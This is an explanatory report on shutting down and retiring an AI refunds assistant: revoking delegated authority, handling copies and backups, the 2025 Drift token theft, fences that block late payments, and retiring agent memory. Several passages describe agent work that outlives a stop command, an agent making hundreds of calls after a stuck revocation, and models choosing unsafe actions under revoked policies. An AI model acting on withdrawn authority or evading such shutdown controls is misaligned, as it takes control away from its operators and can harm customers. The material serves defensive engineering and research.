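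Some agents operate a web browser in which a person has already signed in. Websites can hardly distinguish such an agent's clicks from the person's, and the agent bypasses the controls that apply to programs. To withdraw its access, the retailer would have to sign the manager out of every session, change the password, and make sure the agent couldn't read the new one.

Withdrawing access is even harder when a team shares an assistant. South found no popular protocol for an agent that acts for several people at once. If five employees have each lent the refunds assistant their access, the retailer must revoke five grants, and if it misses one, the assistant may still be able to pay refunds.

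### Revoking one delegation among several

Agents also delegate to other agents. Suppose the retailer, R, has authorised the refunds assistant, A, and a delivery assistant, B. A and B both delegate order look-ups to agent C. A also delegates the collection of returned goods to D, an agent run by a courier company. If R withdraws the authority it gave to A, which agents should lose access?

Liu and colleagues treat the delegations as a graph, G, in which each arrow (or edge) runs from the agent that delegates to the one that receives authority. They write reach(G) for the set of agents that a trusted starting point, here the retailer, can reach by following the arrows. If someone revokes edge e, the agents that should lose authority are

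reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that the retailer could reach before the revocation but can't reach after it. At first the retailer reaches A, B, C and D. Without the edge from R to A, it reaches only B and, through B, C. A and D should therefore lose their authority, while C keeps the authority it has through B.

Simpler methods get this wrong:

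| Method | Agents that lose access | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke A and everything below it | A, C, D | The delivery assistant can no longer look up orders |
| Do the same, but only inside the retailer's own systems | A, C | The courier's agent also keeps its authority |
| Revoke only agents with no remaining path from R | A, D | None |

A program can also make a mistake when the retailer revokes two delegations at once. If the retailer withdraws both assistants' authority, all four agents should lose access. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will find that the first removes A and D and the second removes only B. It misses C because each calculation leaves the other assistant's authority in place. In simulations of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.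 The program can avoid the error by removing both edges before calculating, or by starting the second calculation from the graph left by the first.

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, one of the frameworks in Khan's tests of stop commands. They replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation was correct in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one organisation was correct in 49.0%. Revoking everything cut off all 320 shared agents that should have kept their access. The version confined to one organisation missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost access.

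These percentages are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers chose the workflows and ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times. The formula's perfect score also means little, because the formula defines the right answer. The researchers found some evidence outside the laboratory, where 31 of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications had at least one step with more than one parent. But those graphs show how the programs pass work along, which isn't always how they pass authority.

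The formula applies only when any one valid path is enough to authorise an agent. If the retailer required both assistants to approve C's work, C should stop when either approval ends. The calculation also has to treat each permission separately. If only the refunds assistant had allowed C to read customers' addresses, C should lose that permission and keep the rest.

After a break-in, the retailer would be wise to suspend C until someone has checked it, even though the formula leaves C's authority intact. C may have a valid delegation from the delivery assistant but also have received malicious instructions from the compromised refunds assistant.

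The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and the researchers' design includes signed records so that the courier can check the result for itself. The researchers leave open how the revocation would reach the courier. Some token formats make this harder by letting an agent create a more limited copy of its token without contacting the issuer. The issuer may then have no record of who holds the copies, and South describes revocation in such chains of delegation as largely unsolved. If agents had to request each limited token from a central server, delegation would be slower, but the retailer would have a list of tokens to revoke.

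### Copies, replacements and backups

Copying an assistant can also multiply its authority. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) study agents that change their own code, copy themselves or return to an earlier version. Engineers also change, copy and roll back ordinary assistants, so the same authorization problems apply to them.

In one of their examples, an agent with a spending limit of 100 units produces two successors. A system that checks each successor separately gives both the original limit, so together they can spend 200. The retailer could make the same mistake if it started a second refunds assistant to clear a backlog and each copy kept its own count towards the $5,000 hourly cap. The two could then pay out $10,000 in an hour.

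Zhu and Wang keep the count of units spent in a ledger outside the agents. Every action that needs permission goes through software that checks the ledger first. If the original agent has spent 30 of its 100 units, its successors share the remaining 70. The original loses its authority when its successors start.

Replacing an assistant creates a similar risk. If engineers activate the new version before disabling the old one, a crash between the two steps can leave both able to pay refunds. Zhu and Wang's ledger makes both changes in a single transaction, so the old version loses its authority when the new one gains it. A retailer without such a ledger should disable the old version first and accept a short gap in service, since late refunds do less harm than two assistants working through the same queue.

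The ledger also records each version's ancestors. When someone revokes an ancestor, all of its descendants fail their next check, including any that were offline at the time. The retailer can therefore stop the copies from acting without first finding them all. An ordinary replacement ends the old version's authority without a revocation, so the successor keeps its own.

Backups are a less obvious danger. If an engineer restores last week's refunds assistant, the backup may include last week's credentials and a spending counter that omits everything since. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a restored version gets a new identity and needs new approval, even if its code is identical to the old version's. Restoring it does not reset the spending total or reinstate revoked authority.

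Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases in each of two setups and passed 16 tests that interrupted it with a crash. These results support the logic of the design, but a tool that bypasses the checking software would defeat it, as it would Khan's SoundGate. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends it a request, which a live system would have to do.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

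Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In 2025, intruders stole those tokens.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. They used the tokens to export large amounts of data from August 8 until at least August 18, according to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

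Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The two figures are not directly comparable, and many affected companies may never have announced it.

Several companies took part in withdrawing Drift's access. The times of Salesforce's actions come from Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025).

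| Date in 2025 | Action |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the access and refresh tokens that connect Drift to Salesforce |
| August 28, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift altogether |
| Later on August 28 | Salesforce disables all other Salesloft connections, and Google announces that it has revoked the tokens for Drift's email feature |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
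| September 7 | Salesforce restores the other Salesloft connections but not Drift's |
| September 16 | Drift comes back online, with some connections still missing |

Salesloft first revoked the connections 12 days after the data theft began. According to its first notice, it found the problem and revoked them on the same day, so most of the delay was in detection. Faster revocation technology would have helped little before Salesloft found the problem.

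The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google then found that on August 9 the intruders had used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google announced 19 days later that it had revoked those tokens, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Assuming this on August 20 would have been safer, because the intruders had reached the place where Salesloft kept the tokens.

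Salesloft's early advice carried another risk. When Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens, it asked administrators to reconnect Drift, which gave Drift new tokens. But the investigators' timeline of the intrusion runs until September 5, so a customer who followed the advice promptly gave new credentials to a system that nobody had yet shown to be secure. The retailer should issue new credentials only after someone has established how the thief got the old ones.

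By September 5, Salesloft had replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all its OAuth customers' affected tokens at once. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys, so each of them had to revoke the key at the other service.

The stolen data contained further credentials. The intruders searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any of these. The breach also exposed data from Brightcove, a video technology company. Its *Security update* (2025) urged customers, who may never have used Drift themselves, to replace any credentials they had shared in support conversations.

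In March 2026, only a few months after the breach, Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift and refer customers to a product from the company 1mind. Salesloft had by then merged with Clari, another sales software company. The announcement gives no end date, presents the change as a move to more capable AI, and doesn't mention the theft, so it is unclear how much the theft contributed. Customers who leave will have no emergency to remind them this time, but they will again have to revoke Drift's tokens and any API keys they created for it.

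## Checking that nothing can still act

Even after the retailer has cancelled the refunds assistant's tasks, killed its process and revoked its tokens, a payment may still be on its way. The retailer therefore has to check that nothing the assistant started can still act.

### A refund that outlives the assistant

Suppose the retailer has changed how it pays refunds. The assistant now reserves the money at the payment company and puts a message in a queue. A separate program, the payout worker, later reads the message and sends the payment company an instruction to pay the reserved sum. The worker has its own key, and it also pays compensation for late parcels on the delivery assistant's instructions.

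At 5:00 p.m. the assistant reserves $120 for a broken kettle and queues a message requesting the payment. At 5:01 the manager shuts the assistant down. The task shows as cancelled, the process has exited and the assistant's payment key no longer works. At 5:10 the worker that processes the queue reads the message and pays the $120 with its own key.

The example follows a counterexample in Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026). Everything the manager saw at 5:01 was accurate, but none of it affected the queue, which had already accepted the message, or the worker, which doesn't need the assistant's key to act on it.

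Deleting the payout worker would stop the $120 refund, but it would also stop compensation for late parcels. Cutting off an order look-up agent that two assistants share would be the same mistake. Keeping the worker and relabelling the message as the delivery assistant's would be worse, because the refund would go ahead on authority nobody granted for it.

Zhu and Wang therefore aim for root-scoped quiescence, which is narrower than a complete stop. A root is a source of authority, such as the retailer's grant to the refunds assistant. Root-scoped quiescence means that a withdrawn root can cause no further side effects, while work under other roots continues. The worker may go on compensating customers for late parcels, but it may not pay for the kettle on the refunds assistant's authority.

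### From retirement to certificate

The protocol begins by retiring the root's epoch, a counter like the one in Shajari's trading system. For example, a ledger moves the refunds assistant's root from epoch 7 to epoch 8, after which nobody can issue a credential or delegate authority under epoch 7. This doesn't yet stop the kettle refund, because the message is already in the queue.

In the same transaction, the ledger freezes a list of endpoints (every program, service and message channel reachable by work under the old epoch). The retailer's list would include the queue, the worker, the payment company and the mail service. Freezing the list prevents anyone from getting a clean result by removing a problematic service. The ledger also freezes the list of messages already sent under epoch 7.

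Each service where a side effect can happen then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any new side effect under the retired epoch. The fence must act at the action's commit point, which for the refund is when the payment company accepts the payment instruction. Fences take effect at different times, so the $120 might still go out after the retirement but before the payment company's fence is in place. The protocol allows this, but the payment company must then produce a receipt showing that it accepted the payment before its fence took effect.

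The fourth step accounts for every carrier that depends on the old epoch, such as the queued message and the reservation. Each carrier must have ended, have lost any way to cause a side effect, have a receipt for a payment made before the fence, or have moved to another root. To decide whether a carrier can move, the protocol records which sets of roots would be enough to authorise it. If A is the refunds assistant's root and B is the customer-service team's, there are two cases:

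- {A}, {B}: either root is enough, so the refund can continue under B.
- {A, B}: the refund needs both roots, so it must end when A does.

Even in the first case, the refund doesn't move to B automatically. Someone or something with current authority under B has to approve it again, and the action must stay the same, so a $120 refund can't become a $200 one. Zhu and Wang call this a rebind.

Checking each service separately can still miss a message in transit. The assistant's outbox may be empty because it has just sent the message, and the queue may be empty because the message hasn't arrived. Both readings are correct, and the refund is still coming. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier and requires

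S = T = R

where T is the frozen list of messages sent under the old epoch, S is the set of messages that the senders recorded, and R is the set for which the receiving side recorded a final result. That result must be acceptance, rejection by a fence, or an expiry that the service enforces. If a service accepted the message, the resulting work becomes another carrier to account for. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

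Finally, each service signs a certificate for its own part, and a verifier combines them. The certificates must all refer to the same retirement and the same frozen lists, so last week's certificate from the payment company can't fill a gap in today's evidence. A signed certificate can still be wrong, because the signature only shows who issued it.

### Three outcomes, and why waiting isn't evidence

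The verifier returns one of three outcomes. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and shows no remaining path to a side effect under the old epoch. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found a specific problem, such as a message still in the queue. "Indeterminate" means it has found no problem but lacks the evidence to rule one out. A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, so if the $120 message is still waiting and the mail service hasn't replied, the outcome is "not quiescent".

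Zhu and Wang show why it is unsafe to assume that the mail service has no work left just because it hasn't replied for an hour. The service might hold no leftover work, or it might hold a delayed task that will send an email tomorrow. If the service offers no way to inspect or block such tasks, the retailer sees the same thing in both cases, and another hour of silence doesn't help to tell them apart.

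The retailer's own timer shows only how long the retailer has waited. But if the payment company itself guarantees that unused reservations lapse after seven days, its record of the lapse is evidence about the reservation.

Under this rule, a single service that never responds can prevent the retailer from ever getting a certificate. The retailer can contain the risk, for instance by moving the money out of the account that the service could draw on, but it should still record the outcome as "indeterminate".

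### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases, and all 17 had the expected outcome. In some of them, the expected outcome was that a late action would go through, so the prototype did not stop a late action in every case.

The most useful cases compare three ways of stopping the same work. In each, a separate process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both cases. It also went through in the one case where the prototype retired the epoch but had no fence. With both retirement and a fence, the prototype rejected the action in both cases. It also rejected the action after a restart, and when a second program had loaded the old permissions before the retirement. Since the action was already scheduled in all three comparisons, the fence explains the difference.

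In the two cases with missing evidence, the outcome was correctly "indeterminate". A separately written checker then accepted all 17 records of these runs and rejected all 44 altered versions. Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints in the altered records, so the checker had to detect that the events themselves made no sense.

The test suite used no live providers. The actions were harmless entries in a local file, and names such as "queue" were only labels. Zhu and Wang wrote the protocol, the cases and the checker themselves. The results support the logic of the design, but a retailer couldn't use the protocol with a payment company that offers neither a fence nor suitable receipts.

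*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides better evidence that the problem exists in real software. One test used NATS, a system for passing messages between programs. After a command to delete the waiting messages, the counters for stored and pending messages all read zero. But a program had already received one of the messages, and in all 30 trials it still acted on that message. In another 30 trials, the shutdown waited for that program to finish before reporting completion, and no late action followed.

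Kubernetes, which runs and manages other programs, behaved similarly. Santos-Grueiro paused a request just after the permission check, removed the permission and then let the request continue. Kubernetes rejected new requests but completed the old one in all 30 trials. Checking the permission again at a later stage stopped the old request, although a small gap remained between the second check and the write.

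The third system, Kafka, passes records between programs through a group of servers. Santos-Grueiro's first model of it wrongly treated a revocation as complete once every server had applied it. A request approved earlier could still write its record afterwards, and did in all 10 trials. With a fence that blocked new requests and waited for earlier ones to finish, this happened in none of 10 trials, and unrelated work continued. The full version of the fence lowered throughput by 15% to 19% on the test machines. In the first model, no new request could get approval after a revocation, which was correct, but the retailer needs to know that no more money will move.

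Santos-Grueiro deliberately delayed each request at the worst moment, so these figures don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use. The method also can't detect a path that the analyst forgot to include.

A service may also have a suitable control that the assistant can't use. A program can tell GitHub to merge a code change only if the code is still the version that someone reviewed. Santos-Grueiro tested a GitHub tool for agents that left this condition out, and in a controlled run it merged a different version. Agent tools kept the relevant control intact in 11 of 20 operations and dropped, weakened or moved it in the other nine. The retailer should therefore test a fence through the tool that the assistant uses.

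### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

A revocation has to travel too, and it can get stuck on the way. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its journey to the tool gateways, the programs that allow or block an agent's calls, into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | If the retailer revokes the assistant's access |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The directory lists the access as revoked |
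| C1 | The notice is in a queue | The directory is ready to send it |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | The sender's screen shows "delivered" |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it | The notice would survive a restart |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied it | Each gateway now blocks the assistant |
| C5 | No forbidden side effect has followed | The payment ledger shows no new refunds |

They count a revocation as complete only if C0 holds, and C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on a fixed list, during a stated period. The other stages show only progress.

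In the main experiment, two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers cut one receiver's connection to its gateways but left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so delivery appeared to the sender to have succeeded. But its four gateways kept allowing calls, and 112 of 225 calls took effect in each of 30 rounds. A second set of machines gave the same result. Once the researchers restored the connection, no calls got through.

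The researchers assigned 112 of the calls to the disconnected gateways, so the 49.78% share is a result of the test design, not an incident rate.

They also ran the test with a live agent, using the older model GPT-4.1 mini on ten tasks with files and databases. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways blocked all of them. When the revocation got stuck at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls. All of them went through, and 145 caused side effects. The difference is partly because an agent may give up sooner when its calls keep being blocked. The agent completed only four of 60 task runs, so the test is better evidence of what an agent may attempt after a revocation than of what competent work would look like.

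Liu and colleagues use four verdicts: complete, partial, indeterminate and violated. A violation stays on the record even if the missing gateway later confirms the revocation. This is right, because a late confirmation doesn't reverse a payment already made.

Their method and the protocol with fences complement each other. Watching the payment ledger for an hour can reveal a refund that should not have happened, but it can't rule out one tomorrow. A fence should stop tomorrow's refund if it works and covers every route. The retailer would do well to have the fence and also attempt a $1 test refund under the old authority, then check the ledger for it.

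### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate of quiescence doesn't show that anyone has undone earlier actions. If the $120 went out before the fence, the certificate can be valid even though the money is still gone. The certificate also doesn't show that the customer's complaint has been resolved fairly or that the payout worker is idle.

The certificate also covers only the services on the list. Suppose an engineer gave the assistant access to a gift-card service and never recorded it. The retailer could get a valid certificate while a gift card is still queued to go out. More careful cryptography wouldn't reveal the missing service. The retailer can look for unlisted services in its network logs, its suppliers' invoices and the list of secrets that the assistant could read, but it can't be certain that it has found them all.

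Someone also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Zhu and Wang describe a separate framework for this, from Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026). It sorts the evidence that an agent has been closed down under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and checks it against a stated standard, but doesn't carry out the shutdown. A small deployer can copy this division by having one person stop the assistant and another check the evidence.

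### An inventory for one queued refund

The retailer can apply much of this with a spreadsheet. As a starting point, the Australian government's official guidance, *Decommission*, tells agencies to shut down an agent's processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and resources. But an employee could follow that list and still miss the $120 message, because it is in a queue that other programs share.

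The inventory should list each thing that could still act, along with the evidence that would show it no longer can. In the made-up example below, an engineer sets the payout worker to refuse the assistant's messages at 5:05, five minutes before the worker reads the message about the kettle.

| What is left | How it could still lead to a payment | What closes it | Evidence | Status at 5:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
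| Standby program | Starts a copy of the assistant if the original goes silent | Disable it before the shutdown | Its settings, and a log with no new copy | Closed |
| Queued message | The worker reads it and pays | Make the worker refuse it | A refusal with the message's number | Closed |
| Messages the worker has already taken | The worker pays although the queue is empty | Let it finish or stop it | A result for every message it took | Closed |
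| $120 reservation | Another program with a valid key collects it | Release it | The payment company's confirmation | Open |
| Webhook, an automatic call from the payment company | Restarts the assistant when a reservation is about to lapse | Delete it | A test event that starts nothing | Unknown |
| Nightly job | Starts the assistant, which reads the same complaint | Disable it | The scheduler's list of active jobs | Closed |

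The standby program comes first because the operator has to disable its trigger before stopping the assistant. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a program may start a task when an agent's regular signal stops, so stopping the agent can set off new work. The paper also recommends keeping a record of the work each agent starts or delegates as it runs. If the refunds assistant's harness had kept one, the retailer could fill in most of the table from it instead of asking engineers what they remember.

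At 5:30 the outcome is "not quiescent" because the reservation is open. At 5:40 the payment company confirms that it has released the money, and the outcome becomes "indeterminate" because nobody has tested the webhook. At 5:50 an engineer sends a test event and nothing starts. A colleague who didn't carry out the shutdown checks the evidence and marks this refund as quiescent.

If the payment company hadn't replied by the end of the day, the reservation would have stayed open overnight, with a named person assigned to follow up. Closing it because the workday had ended would have repeated the timeout mistake.

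Each additional queued refund needs two lines of its own, one for the message and one for the reservation. The other four lines cover all the refunds, so 30 queued refunds would need 64 lines, most of which a script could fill in.

The kettle's owner may still be owed $120. An employee can now review the complaint under the customer-service team's authority and, if it is valid, pay the refund. The employee should reuse the original request's idempotency key so that the owner isn't paid twice if the first payment somehow went through.

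## Retiring the assistant's memory

Once nothing can still pay the kettle refund, the retailer can deal with the refunds assistant's memory. The memory can't pay refunds by itself, but it can lead a replacement assistant to pay the wrong ones. It also contains customers' personal details and evidence that the retailer has to keep.

### Where memory lives

Suppose a customer called Ana emailed a retailer's assistant that she needed a refund quickly because she had lost her job. The assistant saved her email and mentioned her job loss in a summary of the day's complaints that night. A week later, it used the summary to update her profile. If the retailer deletes only the email, her job loss will still be in the summary and the profile.

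*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, saved lessons, shared stores and audit records as places where copies of one memory can survive. The retailer also has to consider backups, the provider's copies and any model it has trained on customers' messages.

| Where memory lives | What deletion usually removes | What can remain |
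|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | The stored messages | Summaries and profiles that the model wrote from them |
| Summaries and extracted facts | One entry | The original messages, and later summaries based on the entry |
| Vector index, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning | The entry in search results | The numbers themselves, on disk |
| Knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people and things | One link, or only its "current" status | Other links that express the same fact |
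| Learned skills, meaning procedures the assistant saved from past work | The saved procedure | Copies that other assistants have adopted |
| Caches | A temporary copy | The source, from which software may make a new copy |
| Backups | Nothing, until the backup expires | Everything the store held on the backup date |
| Provider-side copies | Whatever the provider's delete command covers | Logs that the provider keeps under its own terms |
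| Fine-tuned weights, the numbers inside a model that extra training has changed | The training file | The effect of that file on the model |

Deleted text can sometimes be recovered from a vector index, which stores each text as a list of numbers. Many databases delete an entry by hiding it from searches, because rebuilding the index would be slow. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 texts in the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. Searches no longer returned the 500, but the researchers could still read the numbers for all of them in the index file. They then used another model to turn such numbers back into text. From 98 deleted biographies, they recovered about a quarter of the people's names and almost half of the places. The method recovered almost nothing from doctors' shorthand notes, and it requires access to the files, which someone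 who stole an old backup would have.

Some memory software copies a memory while deleting it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. Other systems let memories fade by ranking older ones lower. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that the right question can still retrieve a faded record.

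### Delete, archive, mark or pass on

The retailer can delete a memory, archive it where authorised staff can read it but no assistant can search it, mark it invalid but leave it in the memory store (called soft revocation), or pass it to a successor.

The log of a disputed refund belongs in the archive, since an investigator may need it but a replacement assistant doesn't. An outdated refund policy also belongs there, because someone may later ask which rule applied in January. The record of Ana's job loss has no further use, so the retailer should delete it. A note that one kettle model often leaks could help the replacement assistant, as long as an employee checks it first.

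Permanent retirement makes part of this easier. If the retailer passes nothing on, it can take out the few records it must keep and destroy the rest of the store, without finding every copy of Ana's story. If it encrypted the store from the beginning, destroying the key also makes the encrypted backups unreadable. But the key must be unrecoverable. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that a key deleted from an ordinary SQLite database could still be recovered from the file.

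The same applies to fine-tuned weights. The retailer can delete its fine-tuned model and all copies of it, which avoids the much harder task of removing one customer's influence from a model that stays in use. The provider may still preserve its original model.

### Quarantine before deletion

A hasty deletion can destroy the only evidence of what else needs deleting. Once Ana's email is gone, nobody may be able to tell which of 200 summaries (an illustrative number) drew on it. The retailer should therefore work in this order:

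1. Quarantine the store. No assistant may read or write to it, and the background jobs that summarise or expire old records stop.
2. Record which memories came from which, using identifiers and dates instead of the contents.
3. Choose one of the four treatments for each group of records.
4. Delete the chosen records together with everything based on them, in every location on the list.
5. Rebuild any summary worth keeping from the records that remain.
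6. Check the result.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for deletions during normal operation, in which the system identifies the affected copies, invalidates them, removes them from caches and rebuilds the store from material it is still allowed to use.

The second step is much easier if the assistant kept such records all along. Ameur and colleagues compared a cautious rule, under which everything in the model's prompt is recorded as a source of whatever the model then writes, with a looser rule, under which only the three items that most resemble the new text are recorded. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write summaries and facts from them. After deletion, the topic of 13 secrets was still readable under the looser rule, compared with none under the cautious rule.

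Their system, Linera, enforces the cautious rule through encryption. Each message has its own key, and the key to a summary depends on the keys of everything the model read while writing it. Destroying the key to Ana's email would make the summary and the profile unreadable too, even in a forgotten backup. In the test, an attacker who had every file and all the current keys recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera. When each record had an independent key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied most of the secrets into other records.

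The drawback is that the cautious rule deletes a lot of harmless material. If a summary draws on f messages and the retailer deletes a random share p of all messages, the summary survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of messages therefore destroys about 63% of summaries that each draw on 100 messages, but only about 4% of those that draw on four. In measurements, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Writing new summaries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the assistant's answers. The retailer would have to design the assistant from the start to write summaries that each draw on only a few messages, because retirement is too late to make that choice.

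### Revoked policies that assistants still follow

Soft revocation is attractive because it preserves history and can be undone. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether it also stops an assistant from following the old rule.

The researchers studied five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, then queried it with an ordinary question. They passed the search results to a model, which had to choose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the old policy allowed. In one scenario, the old policy let one reviewer approve a software release, and the new policy didn't. The researchers used nine scenarios and nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, from six companies, and ran ten trials for each combination.

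Revocation failed in three ways:

- **Nobody recorded it.** When the researchers supplied plain text saying that one policy replaced another, cognee, langmem and mem0 kept both policies and marked neither as revoked, in all nine scenarios.
- **The application couldn't see it.** Zep marked some old policies as revoked but left that status out of its search results.
- **The search ignored it.** Graphiti recorded the revocation and showed the status, but returned the old policy anyway.

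mem0 also failed in the third way, but only after the researchers overrode a default setting. With its normal filter on, mem0 withheld records that carried a revocation mark, and the models took no unsafe actions in 810 trials on the same data. When the researchers marked the revocation explicitly, cognee and langmem deleted the old policy. Shen and colleagues write that no system enforces revocation by default, which is too broad for these cases, though it is fair for revocations that the software had to notice by itself.

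In the main results, Graphiti and the altered mem0 each returned the revoked policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above the replacement. The choice of model doesn't affect the search, so these combinations amount to nine scenarios counted nine times. Each store held at most four facts and a search could return ten, so without a filter the old policy was almost bound to appear. In a store with thousands of records, a search might sometimes miss the old policy or the new one.

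The models received the text of both the old and new policies without dates or status, so they had little information for choosing between them. They chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). For Graphiti alone, which ran with its default settings, the share was 44.2%. Individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the more capable ones did not consistently do better.

Shen and colleagues then tried several defences:

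| Defence | Share of trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction in the prompt to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A filter that checks the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter at the store that excludes revoked records | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the model couldn't tell which policy was outdated. The researchers gave the output filter the text of the revoked policy, which it wouldn't have in practice. Only the filter at the store kept the old policy from reaching the model. The researchers didn't test the simple alternative of including each record's date and status in the prompt.

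In four of the scenarios, the prompt contained no rule against the unsafe action, and models took it in 81.0% of trials. In the other five, the prompt explicitly prohibited the action, and models took it in 12.9% of trials, mostly in a single scenario about deleting backups. A prohibition can therefore fail, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much one helps, because the scenarios were different.

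The store filter needs a readable revocation mark. For cases without one, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the assistant and its memory. The guard first withholds records that the store has marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

The guard performed as well as the store filter where marks existed. It also helped on mem0 when the software had failed to detect the revocation, preventing every unsafe action in 810 trials with each of mem0's two settings, while the store filter allowed 5 and 24. On Zep it helped much less, reducing unsafe actions from 364 to 315 in 810 trials and catching only four of 14 revoked records. Unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53 on cognee and from 81 to 83 on Graphiti because the guard sometimes withheld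 the wrong record. On the altered mem0, it hid six of 24 current facts. An earlier version of the guard inferred which record was older from the order of the search results. On a store without dates, it withheld the new policy and kept the old one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

### What a replacement assistant should inherit

Suppose the retailer used to accept refund requests for 60 days after delivery and now accepts them for 30. It retires the refunds assistant and gives its memory to a replacement. A customer asks for a refund on day 45. The replacement searches the memory, finds both policies and may pay under the old one, although it has never worked under that policy and its own instructions are correct.

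Marking the 60-day policy invalid would prevent this only if the memory store recorded the mark and every search excluded marked entries. Moving the policy to an archive that the replacement can't search is safer. The replacement should get the current policy from the policy document itself, which the retailer's monitoring list already requires software to check before each refund.

The old assistant's notes on past decisions are a less obvious problem. A note such as "approved on day 45, within the refund period" isn't a policy, so nobody would think to revoke it, but a model can infer the 60-day rule from it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving agents' unsafe decisions as ordinary records and giving new agents a related task. Even with the revoked policy filtered out, the new agents chose the unsafe action in 72% of 356 runs. Two rounds later the share was 83%. When the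 notes instead went through Graphiti's normal intake, which stored only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as outdated, the first-round share was 7.5%. A retailer that deliberately saves every decision for the next assistant is closer to the first case.

Asking a second assistant to review the first helps little if both search the same memory. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, a reviewing agent that searched with its own question chose it too in 341 of 354 runs. Filtering every agent's searches reduced unsafe actions to zero, so the retailer has to filter the reviewer's searches as well.

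*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that learn from their own work. The researchers describe how information that was legitimate when an agent saved it can become unsafe when reused in another task under different conditions. They found little evidence on how to repair everything later derived from such a record.

The retailer should therefore start the replacement with an empty memory and add only what someone has approved. This loses some useful experience. But if the old notes contain, say, 50 useful facts about products, an employee can review them in an afternoon, while checking thousands of past decisions for traces of an old rule could take weeks.

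### Erasing personal data and keeping records

In April, Ana asks the retailer to erase everything it has stored about her. Its accountants are still investigating duplicate refunds, including one of hers, so the retailer must work out whether it can erase her data and still finish the investigation.

If the retailer sells to people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. However, a company may keep data that another law requires it to keep, such as payment records for tax purposes, or data that it needs for legal claims. Article 5 limits how long a company may keep data that identifies people, but also requires the company to be able to show that it complies with the rules. Keeping a copy of Ana's data to prove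 that it was deleted would defeat the purpose, because the retailer would still have the data.

The exceptions cover particular data, so the retailer can't use them to keep the whole memory store in case it proves useful. It can probably justify keeping the amount and date of Ana's refunds, but would struggle to justify keeping her account of losing her job.

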